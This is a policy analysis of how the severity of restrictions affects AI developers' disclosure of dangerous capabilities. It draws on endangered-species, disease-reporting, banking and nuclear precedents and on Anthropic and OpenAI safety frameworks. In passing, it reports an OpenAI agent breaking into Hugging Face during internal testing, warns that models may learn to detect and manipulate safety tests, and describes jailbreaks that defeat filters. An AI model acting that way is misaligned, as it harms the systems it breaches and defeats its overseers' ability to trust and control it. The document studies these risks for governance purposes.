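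These landowners mostly prevented the evidence from arising by logging early. Some people instead hid the presence of woodpeckers by killing them, a practice nicknamed "shoot, shovel, and shut up." *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2004) reports that two executives of a Florida development company were fined a total of $400,000 for this crime in 1987. Early logging was legal, and it was cheap because owners interested only in timber would normally cut southern pine at 30 to 35 years anyway. Owners who had kept older trees for hunting or scenery lost some enjoyment but earned more from their timber.

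The damage may have been large relative to what the Act protected. Lueck and Michael (2003) estimate that six years of early logging in North Carolina destroyed enough habitat for 25 to 76 colonies. In the Sandhills, the region of the state with the most woodpeckers, the lost habitat could have supported 21 to 67 colonies, while private land there had only 84 in the early 1980s. But these figures assume that woodpeckers would have moved into all the lost forest. The Act also stopped owners from logging around existing colonies, and nobody knows how much of that forest they would otherwise have logged, so the Act's net effect on the woodpecker could be positive or negative.

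#### Limiting the consequences for landowners

The US Fish and Wildlife Service, which enforces the Act, relaxed the rules in the 1990s. In 1992, it drafted guidance that roughly halved the area of old pine an owner had to protect. In 1995, it offered the first safe harbor agreements, under which owners protect the woodpeckers they already have and face no new restrictions if more arrive. By 2015, owners had enrolled almost 2.5 million acres, home to 835 groups of woodpeckers, according to the agency's *US Fish and Wildlife Service, States Celebrate 20th Anniversary Safe Harbor* (2015).

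Early logging seems to have declined. In a 2004 paper, Lueck and Michael found little sign of it in a survey of 530 North Carolina landowners covering 1993 to 1997. Having many colonies nearby lowered the age at which owners cut their trees by about 0.7 years, compared with 2 years in a similar analysis of 1980s data, and the 0.7-year estimate was not statistically significant under their preferred method. They suggest that softer rules may have removed most of the incentive, or that the survey, which had less information about the trees, may have missed an effect that was still there.

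One detail in the survey supports the idea that cost matters. A restriction costs less for owners who sell pine needles as garden mulch, because they can rake up the needles without disturbing woodpeckers. These owners showed no tendency to log early when woodpeckers were nearby.

Byl (2019), in *Perverse Incentives and Safe Harbors in the Endangered Species Act*, tested the agreements more directly with records for individual parcels of land. Joining the program was associated with a 7 to 13 percentage point drop in logging, at least as large as the increase that Lueck and Michael had attributed to the Act. However, owners chose whether to join, and the Fish and Wildlife Service acknowledges that many in the Sandhills already managed their forests in ways that suited woodpeckers. Byl used statistical methods designed to correct for differences between owners who joined and those who didn't,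 but these methods can correct only for differences that are captured in the records or stay constant over time.

An earlier dissertation, *Toward More Effective Endangered Species Regulation* (Byl, 2015), describes the effect of the agreements as modest. It also reports a computer-based experiment in which participants made decisions under different policies. Strong financial incentives encouraged cooperation most, and weak ones did surprisingly little. This suggests that a small payment to a developer facing a large loss might achieve nothing.

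There is also evidence that most landowners had little to fear. In *The Cost of Species Protection*, Frank, Auffhammer and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that the Act lowers land values and found that it might have harmed extremely few parcels. They do not rule out large losses in a few places with tight restrictions. Their result is compatible with a minority of owners near woodpeckers logging early, but it is evidence against the idea that the Act drives landowners in general to destroy habitat.

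### Countries that report outbreaks

A government that detects a dangerous disease can ask for help or keep quiet. In November 2002, health officials in China's Guangdong province told the national health ministry about a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases, according to *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007). China did not promptly report the outbreak to the rest of the world. In late February 2003, an infected doctor from Guangdong spent one night in a Hong Kong hotel and passed the disease, SARS, to at least 16 people, some of whom carried it abroad. SARS had killed more than 800 people by June, according to Resources' *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks*.

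Malani and Laxminarayan (2011), in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, model the decision as a signaling game, in which other countries draw conclusions from what a government reports and from its silence. The government has evidence of an outbreak that nobody else can see, and the evidence may be wrong. If it reports, it may receive medical help but will probably lose trade. If it stays silent, it may keep its trade, but the disease is more likely to spread. In simplified form, the government reports when

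trade lost after a report − value of medical help ≤ trade lost through suspicion + extra damage from an uncontained outbreak.

The developer's reporting condition has no term like the medical help on the left or the loss from suspicion on the right. The loss from suspicion leads to the model's least obvious result, that some sanctions encourage reporting. If trading partners also restrict countries that report nothing, because they fear an undetected outbreak, a country loses more by staying silent and, by comparison, less by reporting. Closer inspection of AI developers that report little, which Kaplow and Shavell's analysis also favors, could have a similar effect.

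Malani and Laxminarayan also find that better diagnostic tests do not necessarily increase reporting. When a test is unreliable, trading partners know that a positive result may be a false alarm, so they may respond mildly. When the test is accurate, they believe the result and impose heavier sanctions, so the government has more to lose by revealing it. Better tests for dangerous AI capabilities could discourage reporting in the same way if the restriction depends on how convincing the evidence is.

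A more promising approach is informal surveillance, meaning news reports, rumors and other information that reaches outsiders without going through the government. Malani and Laxminarayan find that it is an important way for outbreaks to become public and is less likely to discourage disclosure. A government has less to gain by keeping quiet if other countries may hear of the outbreak anyway.

#### Meningitis reports from Africa

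*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) tested how incentives affect reporting, using meningitis reports from 54 African countries to the World Health Organization (WHO). The data run from 1966 to 2002, but the main analysis starts in 1980. Two events changed the incentives to report. In 1988, after an outbreak during the annual Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia began requiring pilgrims to be vaccinated against meningitis, which many could not afford. Saudi officials reportedly concentrated on travelers from countries where the disease was common, so reporting cases might cause trouble for a country's own pilgrims. In 1996, an international group began supplying subsidized vaccines to countries that could show they had an epidemic.

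Countries' reporting changed with the incentives. Under the Saudi rule, the share of countries reporting any meningitis fell by about 5 percentage points a year relative to the earlier trend. After the vaccine program began, it rose by about 6 points a year. Reports of measles, which neither policy covered, showed no similar change. With measles as a comparison, the rise after 1996 remains clear, but the fall after 1988 becomes smaller and only marginally significant.

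The countries that stopped reporting were mostly those where an outbreak would have been easy to hide. Twenty-one of the 54 countries are in the "meningitis belt," where epidemics have long been common. They had reported more than four times as many cases per country as the others, and nobody would have believed them if they had suddenly reported none. Their reporting fell much less, and because they accounted for most of the cases, the total number of reported cases did not drop significantly. This is the best evidence here that the chance of detection affects reporting, since countries facing the same Saudi rule behaved differently depending on whether they could plausibly hide an outbreak.

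Laxminarayan and colleagues considered whether the Saudi rule had reduced meningitis itself by getting more people vaccinated. In that case, reporting should also have dropped sharply in the countries with the most cases, and it did not. The WHO also standardized its reporting methods when the vaccine program started, which could explain part of the later rise. But better methods should have raised reporting most inside the belt, and the rise was larger outside it. The researchers still caution that a study of this kind cannot prove cause and effect.

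When a country reports no cases, the data also cannot show whether it is concealing them or has stopped looking for them. Laxminarayan and colleagues expect some countries to stop looking, because a government with little reason to report cases also has little reason to maintain good surveillance.

The vaccine program left the Saudi rule in full force but gave countries a reward that they could get only by reporting, much as payment for culled livestock gives farmers a reason to report a sick herd. The vaccines also helped to contain the epidemic. An authority could do something similar by offering a developer expert help with repairing a reported model, but many developers would value such help far less than poor countries valued vaccines.

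#### Omicron and the new health regulations

Some countries report disease threats even when the consequences are harsh, as South Africa did in 2021. On November 24, it told the WHO about a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron. The next day, Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries, and from November 29 the United States barred most travelers from eight. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in detecting variants. Dutch officials then found Omicron in samples taken on November 19 and 23, so it had reached Europe before South Africa reported it. The United States lifted its ban at the end of December, by which time the variant was spreading quickly among Americans.

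The bans did not stop South African scientists from reporting new variants. They announced two more Omicron variants, BA.4 and BA.5, in April 2022. Punishment therefore does not always stop disclosure, but this case does not contradict the reporting condition, because concealment had little chance of success. Laboratories in several countries were sequencing the virus and sharing the results in public databases, so another one would probably have identified Omicron within days or weeks. South African scientists also had professional reasons to publish, and no single official could easily have stopped them all. Countries with weaker laboratories could avoid the same treatment by sequencing fewer samples, but nobody has measured whether that happened.

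International law gives a country that reports an outbreak little protection from travel restrictions. The International Health Regulations require states to notify the WHO of events that may become international emergencies. They also let the WHO act on information from other sources and ask a government to confirm it. A state that blocks travelers from an affected country must explain its reasons, and the WHO can ask it to reconsider but cannot overrule it.

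In June 2024, WHO member states agreed on amendments to the regulations, which took effect for most countries in September 2025. The United States rejected them. The amendments create a higher alert level called a pandemic emergency, set up a mechanism to help poorer countries find funding, and require the WHO to work for fair access to vaccines and other health products during an emergency. A new committee will oversee implementation but can only advise, not punish. A country in South Africa's position could therefore hope for more help than in 2021 but could still face travel bans. Access to health products is also supposed to depend on need, so reporting early doesn't give a country priority. This is a weaker incentive than the meningitis program offered, and it is too early to tell whether it changes reporting.

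### How far the evidence applies to AI developers

In all three fields, some people or governments disclosed less, or removed what they would have had to disclose, when disclosure had worse consequences for them. Some AI developers would probably do the same. But most owners near woodpeckers did not log earlier than they otherwise would have, and most meningitis-belt countries kept reporting, so a halt would not necessarily lead every developer to hide its findings.

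However, average results are less reassuring when there are so few frontier developers. Most of a forest survives if one landowner in ten cuts down old pines, but if one AI company in ten conceals a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, the honesty of the other nine does not reduce the danger from that model. An authority has to plan for the developer most likely to conceal a grave finding, and results from large populations are little help in predicting which one that will be.

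Companies may also respond more strongly than individuals. In an early analysis of the woodpecker data, *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act*, Michael (1998) found that industrial landowners reacted to the risk of regulation while small private owners did not. Lueck and Michael's 2003 article found no difference in how often the two groups logged overall, but that doesn't measure how they reacted to woodpeckers. A frontier developer has lawyers who will read a response schedule closely, so it is less likely than a pilot to overestimate a mild consequence or overlook a severe one.

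Pilots and governments also have a stronger personal reason for caution than AI companies do. An ill pilot may die in a crash, and a government that hides an epidemic exposes its own population first. Many pilots and governments have concealed problems anyway. A developer would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe its model caused, so concern for its own safety is unlikely to make it more open than they were.

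Frontier developers are easier to watch than pilots because there are so few of them. The FAA cannot track the doctor's visits of hundreds of thousands of pilots, but a government could place inspectors at every frontier developer. Journalists, customers and former employees also watch these companies closely. A developer that has released a model publicly is in much the same position as a country in the meningitis belt, because outsiders expect problems and can often find them. The same is true when an incident has a victim outside the company. Hugging Face, for example, might have discovered that OpenAI's agents had broken into it even if OpenAI had not disclosed this. A dangerous result from a model used only inside the company is more like a small outbreak in a country where nobody expects one, and the meningitis data suggest that reporting will suffer most in such cases.

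Avoidance may be less attractive to developers than to pilots because developers have commercial reasons to test, but those reasons are stronger for some dangers than for others. Programming tests help a company sell its model and can also reveal much about the model's ability to attack software. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons have less commercial use, so developers have less reason to run them if a bad result could lead to a halt.

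AI developers could also act early to avoid a restriction, as landowners did by logging, and some of these actions would improve safety. A developer could keep few records of what its models do or design an evaluation so that it never produces a clear result. Both would leave the danger in place with less evidence of it. But a developer could also remove material about dangerous viruses from a model's training data. This would do what the authority wants, whereas cutting down pines destroys what the Endangered Species Act is meant to protect. A severe restriction can therefore improve safety before anyone reports anything, provided that the developer finds it easier to remove the danger than to hide it.

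The success of safe harbor agreements would be harder to repeat with AI developers. The Fish and Wildlife Service loses little by promising not to restrict land when more woodpeckers arrive, because without the promise the owner might have kept them away. A similar promise to a developer would leave a newly discovered danger unrestricted. The FAA's decision to stop requiring chief pilot reports is safer to copy, because it made disclosure less burdensome without changing the medical requirements for flying.

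Federal forests suggest another approach, which is to let people who lose nothing by finding a danger decide whether to look for it. Lueck and Michael (2004) argue that public land managers have little incentive to log early because they do not profit from the timber. In the Pacific Northwest, logging on federal land fell steeply once courts began to protect the northern spotted owl, although the regional figures don't rule out other causes. An AI company's managers do profit from the model they test, so this approach would require outside evaluators to choose and run the most important tests.

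## Choosing the mildest response: added safeguards

Frontier developers already impose something like triggered restrictions on themselves. Since 2023, many have published safety frameworks that work much like a response schedule, with the company promising to add certain safeguards if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls these promises "if-then commitments." In its example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would release it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such help, and would store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. The developer would hold the model back until it could do both.

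A commitment like this is mild if the company has its safeguards ready when a model crosses the threshold, and severe if the safeguards aren't ready, because the company has then promised to pause. Companies write these frameworks, run the tests and enforce the results themselves, so their record is an imperfect guide to how they would deal with a government. But it is the best available evidence of what developers admit when the consequence is mild, and of what happens to a severe consequence as it gets closer.

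### Thresholds and conditions for halting

METR compared 12 company frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All 12 included safeguards for released models, and 11 included measures against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 gave conditions for halting both. Amazon, xAI and Naver covered only deployment, Magic and NVIDIA covered only development, and Cohere covered neither.

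Some of these conditions were firmer than others. Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if the company could not reduce the risk. Google DeepMind's first framework, which the Carnegie Endowment quotes, let the company either pause or adopt "additional protocols" such as more precise tests, so it could keep working while it looked for a clearer answer.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

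Until 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was built around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of increasingly strict safeguards. All its models ran under ASL-2 until May 2025. The next level, ASL-3, applied to any model that reached certain thresholds. It also applied, as Anthropic explained, to any model the company had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below those thresholds, so doubt alone was enough to require more safeguards.

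### Acting before the evidence was clear

In each case, a developer said publicly that it was unsure, or found it hard to be sure, that a model was below a threshold.

| Date | Model | Ability in question | Developer's conclusion | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Helping people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction | Not yet determined | Applied ASL-3 safeguards |
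| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent | Helping a novice cause severe biological harm | No definitive evidence | Applied its High safeguards |
| August 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 (thinking version) | Same as for ChatGPT Agent | No definitive evidence | Applied its High safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | Doing all the work of an entry-level AI researcher | Threshold not crossed, but increasingly hard to rule out | Published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model |
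| August 2026 | OpenAI's Astra | Breaking into well-defended systems without human help | Could not rule out the Critical threshold | Slowed the release and began rewriting its framework |

Anthropic had prepared for the first of these decisions. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company's previous model did not need ASL-3 safeguards, but that it expected one of its next models to need them. It applied the safeguards to Opus 4 before establishing whether the model needed them, so that it could test and improve them before they became necessary. Anthropic also reserved the right to relax the safeguards if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

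The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read requests and answers and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It said the classifiers required a moderate amount of extra computing and acknowledged that they would sometimes block legitimate questions. In February, Anthropic (2026) said it had introduced ASL-3 at "reasonable costs" to the company.

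OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) justifies the July 2025 decision on the grounds that earlier models were already close to the High threshold, and a series of small gains could carry a model across it without any single release standing out. The test results were mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, gave the agent ten very difficult biology questions that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3, but it did no better than o3 on a set of hard virology questions. Outside experts thought it could compress days of research into minutes, but they also found errors that could set a moderately experienced person back by months. A company that wanted to keep its model below the threshold could have used these results as an excuse.

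An OpenAI employee said publicly that releasing the agent without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible," according to Fortune (2025). The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, praised the precautionary rating in NTI's *Risky Business* as an example for other developers. Such praise partly offsets the disadvantages of making a declaration. OpenAI used almost the same words when it gave GPT-5 the same rating.

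These precautionary decisions provided protection but were less useful as disclosure. A government learns much less from "we cannot rule it out" than from "this model is dangerous." Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, but it concedes that its uncertainty made for a weak case. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not establish that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

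Anthropic (2026) decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that the judgment was more subjective than it would have liked. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to write a case identifying the main risks from a model with harmful goals and explaining how it had reduced them. Anthropic still published a report on sabotage risk, as it had earlier promised to do for models of this strength, which gave readers much of the information that the case would have contained.

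### What happened to the promises to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, implicitly required the company to pause training temporarily if its models outgrew its ability to follow the safety procedures their safety levels called for. OpenAI's first framework barred the company from releasing any model that scored above "medium" after safeguards, and from further developing any that scored above "high."

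Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote exceptions into their safeguard commitments. Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic's exception grew in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI. In 2023, it covered only an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI added a similar exception in April 2025, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025).

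Anthropic did not have to pause for Opus 4, because it had its ASL-3 safeguards ready. But it had also made the standard easier to meet in the month it released the model. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that on May 14, 2025, the company stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that the weapons danger came mostly from large numbers of users getting around a model's restrictions, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little to it. Six weeks earlier, it had dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below.

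The precautionary label may have mattered here too. In the discussion of the post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had technically kept its original commitment, since it had never determined that Opus 4 crossed the threshold. A company that treats a model "as if" it were dangerous can add safeguards without taking on the other duties that a firm conclusion would bring.

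#### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed the general commitment to pause. It gave three reasons: test results were too ambiguous to persuade others, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the higher requirements alone. It cited a study in which RAND called the strongest level of security for model weights "currently not possible." It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

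Another of Anthropic's reasons bears directly on how severe a restriction should be. As Williams and Freund summarize it, crossing a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. This is the problem that the reporting condition describes, and a frontier developer recognized it in its own rules.

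The rewrite also replaced the AI research threshold. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had found it hard to rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached that threshold. The old policy had a lower threshold, for automating entry-level research, and a higher one, for dramatically speeding up AI progress. The new policy kept only a version of the higher one. Anthropic revised this threshold again in April and July, explaining that it was difficult to define in practice.

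In place of the pause, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering some internal models as well as released ones. If it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analyzed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The company has in effect weakened the link between admitting a danger and having to stop, hoping to make honesty easier. Williams and Freund welcome the reports but doubt that they can replace a pause. A company that stopped would credibly signal danger, while one that reported unacceptable risk and then justified going ahead would attract less attention. Anthropic also still decides what to redact, and outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

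Anthropic still firmly commits to delay in two situations. It will hold back a model capable of automating AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, but Anthropic has not matched them. In both situations, Anthropic would lose less ground than usual by delaying, or would be at less of a disadvantage to careless rivals. The company says it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

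#### OpenAI's Astra

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Goryachev, a commentator on AI governance, notes that OpenAI had never placed a model in that category and that the finding was preliminary. OpenAI also made several changes to its safety practices, citing Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Chief executive Sam Altman explained that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outran safety work.

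It is hard to say whether this counts as keeping a promise to pause, because the framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model and a halt only if those safeguards fall short. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI was also replacing the framework at the time, because it considered rules written largely in 2023 obsolete for models that can hack on their own. The same month, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed.

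### Candor or convenience

This record may show that mild consequences make companies candid. OpenAI and Anthropic applied safeguards in response to evidence they could easily have disputed, as the reporting condition would lead us to expect when a restriction is mild. A more skeptical reading is that companies admit only what does them little harm and rewrite any rule that is about to burden them heavily.

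The declarations of 2025 do not settle whether mild consequences lead developers to declare dangerous findings. Anthropic had described its plans for ASL-3 as early as October 2024 and had paid for much of the work by the following May, so declaring that Opus 4 might need the safeguards added little cost. The companies also chose their own thresholds and ran most of the tests. A developer that crossed a threshold without telling anyone would not appear in the table, so we cannot tell from the record how often developers fail to declare even when the consequences are mild.

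Astra is the best evidence against the skeptical reading. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed a doubt about its most serious category and accepted a delay to an important product. But it did so just after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, when its models were under close scrutiny and a hidden finding was more likely to come out.

The skeptical reading explains the revisions better. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause before keeping that promise had required any sacrifice, and thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers regard this as breaking its commitments. But the company made the change openly and kept its existing safeguards. It says it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but chose not to because that would have defeated their purpose. Its worry about pausing alone is also reasonable. A company loses more by pausing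 when its competitors carry on, so it might accept a restriction that applied to everyone.

Whatever the companies' motives, an authority can expect reasonable cooperation with a rule that requires affordable safeguards when there is doubt. It should not count on a halt that is promised only in a company's own framework, because the company can revise the framework when a halt becomes likely. California and New York can fine companies that break their frameworks, but the threat of a fine gives companies another reason to revise a difficult promise before they break it.

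### Choosing a first response

The first response to a finding should be cheap enough that almost any developer would accept it. In the invented example, added safeguards cost $20 million and the reporting limit is about $171 million, so the developer would still report even if the safeguards cost eight times as much. An authority can keep the cost down by requiring safeguards that target only the specific danger. Anthropic's classifiers block a narrow class of weapons-related material, so most customers are unaffected. A filter that blocked all questions about biology would be simpler to build but would drive away researchers and students.

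Safeguards also need to start working quickly, so developers must build them before they have a finding. Anthropic took months to prepare for ASL-3. If it had begun only after a worrying test, it would have had to choose between delaying Opus 4 and releasing it with weaker protection. An authority could require every frontier developer to keep the next set of safeguards ready and to demonstrate them in a drill. Developers would bear the cost whether or not they reported anything, so the requirement would not discourage reports. It would even encourage reports slightly, because a developer that had already built the safeguards would pay less to switch them on.

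The authority should be able to measure whether the danger has fallen. The Carnegie Endowment describes a suitable test, in which an independent team tries to get dangerous help from the model and approves the safeguards only if the attempts fail. Running the same attacks before and after adding the safeguards would give a rough measure of the improvement, and testing a sample of ordinary questions would show how many the filter wrongly blocks. Security is harder to check from outside. One critic of *ChatGPT Agent*'s safeguards says OpenAI's security standard is so vague that outsiders could not disprove a claim to have met it. For future models, Anthropic has moved from fixed lists of controls toward asking developers for a strong argument that the risk is low. This is more flexible, but Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what a good argument is. If the authority accepts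 such arguments, it needs experts who can evaluate them and reject the weak ones.

Safeguards should apply unless the developer can show that the model is well below the threshold, as under Anthropic's old rule. Developers then gain much less from ordering another round of tests or leaving a result ambiguous, because uncertainty no longer postpones the safeguards. They also gain nothing by stopping tests early if the authority treats a weak test as a failure to show safety. The developer should be able to remove the safeguards if better evidence clears the model, as Anthropic reserved the right to do.

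This low standard of evidence is acceptable only because the response is mild. Imposing safeguards on a harmless model would cost the developer in the example $20 million, while halting it would cost $900 million. If doubt alone could lead to a halt, developers would again have a strong reason not to look for evidence that might raise doubts.

### What safeguards cannot stop

Filters work only while the developer controls the model. Anyone who steals the weights, or downloads them once they are published, can remove the model's training to refuse dangerous requests and run it without any filter. ASL-3 security is designed mainly to stop criminals and other attackers without state backing. It is not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign government.

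Even when the weights are secure, some users will get past the safeguards. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 filters to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably defeat a model's restrictions and let a user extract long sequences of instructions for a weapon. They are not meant to stop every narrower jailbreak or to block single facts that are already easy to find. Anthropic also expected people to discover new jailbreaks, so it has to keep updating its defenses. A safeguard that passes a test could fail it three months later, so an authority would need to repeat the test.

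Safeguards against misuse also do little when a model causes harm without a malicious user. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased and in an internal test, so a filter on customers' requests would not have stopped it. Developers can respond to this danger by monitoring the model's actions, limiting its access to sensitive systems and reviewing the code it writes. But these measures rely on tests of how the model behaves, and Anthropic warns that models may become better at detecting and manipulating such tests. In cybersecurity, a filter also has trouble telling attackers from defenders, because both often ask the same questions about the same flaws. Blocking both would leave the flaws unrepaired, so an authority may need to decide who can use the model.

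## Adding steps between safeguards and a halt

When a filter cannot separate attackers from defenders, an authority can use staged access, one of several possible steps between added safeguards and a halt. With these steps, an authority can respond to a danger that safeguards don't contain without immediately ordering a halt, the outcome developers most want to avoid. But a developer deciding whether to report will also consider what further restrictions might follow.

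### Starting mild and escalating

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, set out the best-known theory of graduated enforcement, which they picture as a pyramid. At the base, an inspector tries to persuade a firm to fix a problem. If the firm refuses, the regulator sends a warning letter, then seeks a fine, then a criminal prosecution, and finally suspends or revokes the firm's license. Most cases should end near the base because firms know that continued refusal leads to harsher penalties.

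Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a regulator whose only power is to revoke licenses is often weak. Taking a television station off the air, for example, is so drastic that the public would accept it only for extraordinary offenses. Stations know this, so the threat does little to stop ordinary offenses. An AI authority that could only order halts would have the same problem with moderately serious findings.

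Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that how an agency enforces rules affects what it learns. Braithwaite watched inspections of coal mines and nursing homes, where managers often took the inspector aside to point out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix. Inspectors who behaved like tough enforcers learned little. But Ayres and Braithwaite think managers would have less reason to talk to an agency that never punished anyone, since some of them inform partly to protect themselves.

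The evidence that enforcement pyramids work is limited. A survey of 96 Australian regulators found a group that had enormous powers but almost never used them, which fits the theory, but it was impossible to tell from the data whether these agencies achieved more than others. Ayres and Braithwaite also concede that persuasion fails against a determined profit-seeker whom the regulator will meet only once. Frontier developers deal with governments repeatedly, which favors starting with mild measures, but if a model could cause a catastrophe, the authority may not get a chance to try stronger ones.

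In Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, the regulator escalates when a firm refuses to cooperate, so a cooperative firm has little reason to fear the most severe sanctions. An AI authority, however, may have to escalate against a developer that has done everything the authority asked, because the safeguards failed or the model proved more dangerous than anyone thought.

### Banks and their capital

US banking law restricts a bank more tightly as its capital falls. Capital is roughly what would remain if the bank sold its assets and paid its debts. Congress created this scheme, called prompt corrective action, in 1991, after regulators had allowed many insolvent savings institutions to stay open and run up further losses. Banks calculate their own capital and report it every quarter. The law uses several capital ratios, and the table gives two of them. A bank that falls short on any one ratio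 drops to the lower level.

| Level | Total capital, as a share of assets weighted by risk | Core capital, as a share of all assets | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | Must submit a plan to restore capital, usually within 45 days; limits on growth |
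| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Regulator may force it to raise capital, merge or replace managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | Separate test | Tangible equity of 2% or less | Regulator normally takes control within 90 days |

This is close to a complete response schedule. The thresholds are public, the consequences grow with the danger, and regulators have little freedom to delay at the bottom level. A bank must also file a report whether the news is good or bad. But it can be slow to recognize losses, and its capital falls only once it recognizes them. Managers have to judge which borrowers will fail to repay, and those at a bank just above a threshold have a reason to be optimistic.

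The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded in 2011 that prompt corrective action had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund from the 2008 financial crisis. Most of the banks that went through the process failed, and their failures cost the fund about as much, relative to the banks' assets, as those of banks that had never gone through it. Other warning signs, such as poor-quality loans and heavy lending on property, had appeared before capital fell.

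The thresholds may still have helped, since some banks may have raised capital early to stay above them, and those banks would not appear among the failures. But the review shows that even when a schedule triggers prompt action, that action can come late if the measure it relies on lags. Silicon Valley Bank was still well capitalized on paper shortly before it collapsed in March 2023. At the end of 2022, it had about $15 billion of unrealized losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its equity of about $16 billion. Accounting rules let it leave those losses out of its capital.

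A developer's test scores could be late in the same way. If a schedule depended on a single score, a developer could meet every deadline and still report the danger months after its engineers first saw signs of it. An authority could add earlier triggers that are harder to adjust, such as a sharp jump in related abilities or a successful attack by an outside tester.

### Nuclear plants and the Action Matrix

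The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assigns colors to both the performance indicators that plant owners submit every quarter and its own inspection findings. Green means very low safety significance, White low, Yellow moderate and Red high. The colors largely determine where a plant falls in a table called the Action Matrix. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) describes the version in force since May 14.

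| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee Response | Only Green results, or White findings the owner identified itself | Routine inspections |
| 2. Regulatory Response | Other White results | An extra inspection of the cause and the repair |
| 3. Degraded Performance | One Yellow result | A deeper inspection and a meeting with senior managers |
| 4. Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone | Several Yellow results or one Red | A broad inspection and binding follow-up of a written improvement plan; possible orders, including shutdown |
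| 5. Unacceptable Performance | The NRC no longer has reasonable assurance that the owner can or will protect the public | A shutdown order |

No color leads automatically to a shutdown. A Red result puts a plant in Column 4, where the NRC can order a shutdown but does not have to. Placement in Column 5 depends on a judgment about the owner, such as whether it has repeatedly failed to fix serious problems. An owner that reports a bad result can therefore expect to keep running the plant if it deals with the problem, much as in Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. The NRC can safely allow this partly because a nuclear plant has several layers of protection, so one weakness seldom means an imminent accident. By contrast, an AI model that can help design a pathogen might have little besides its filters to protect the public.

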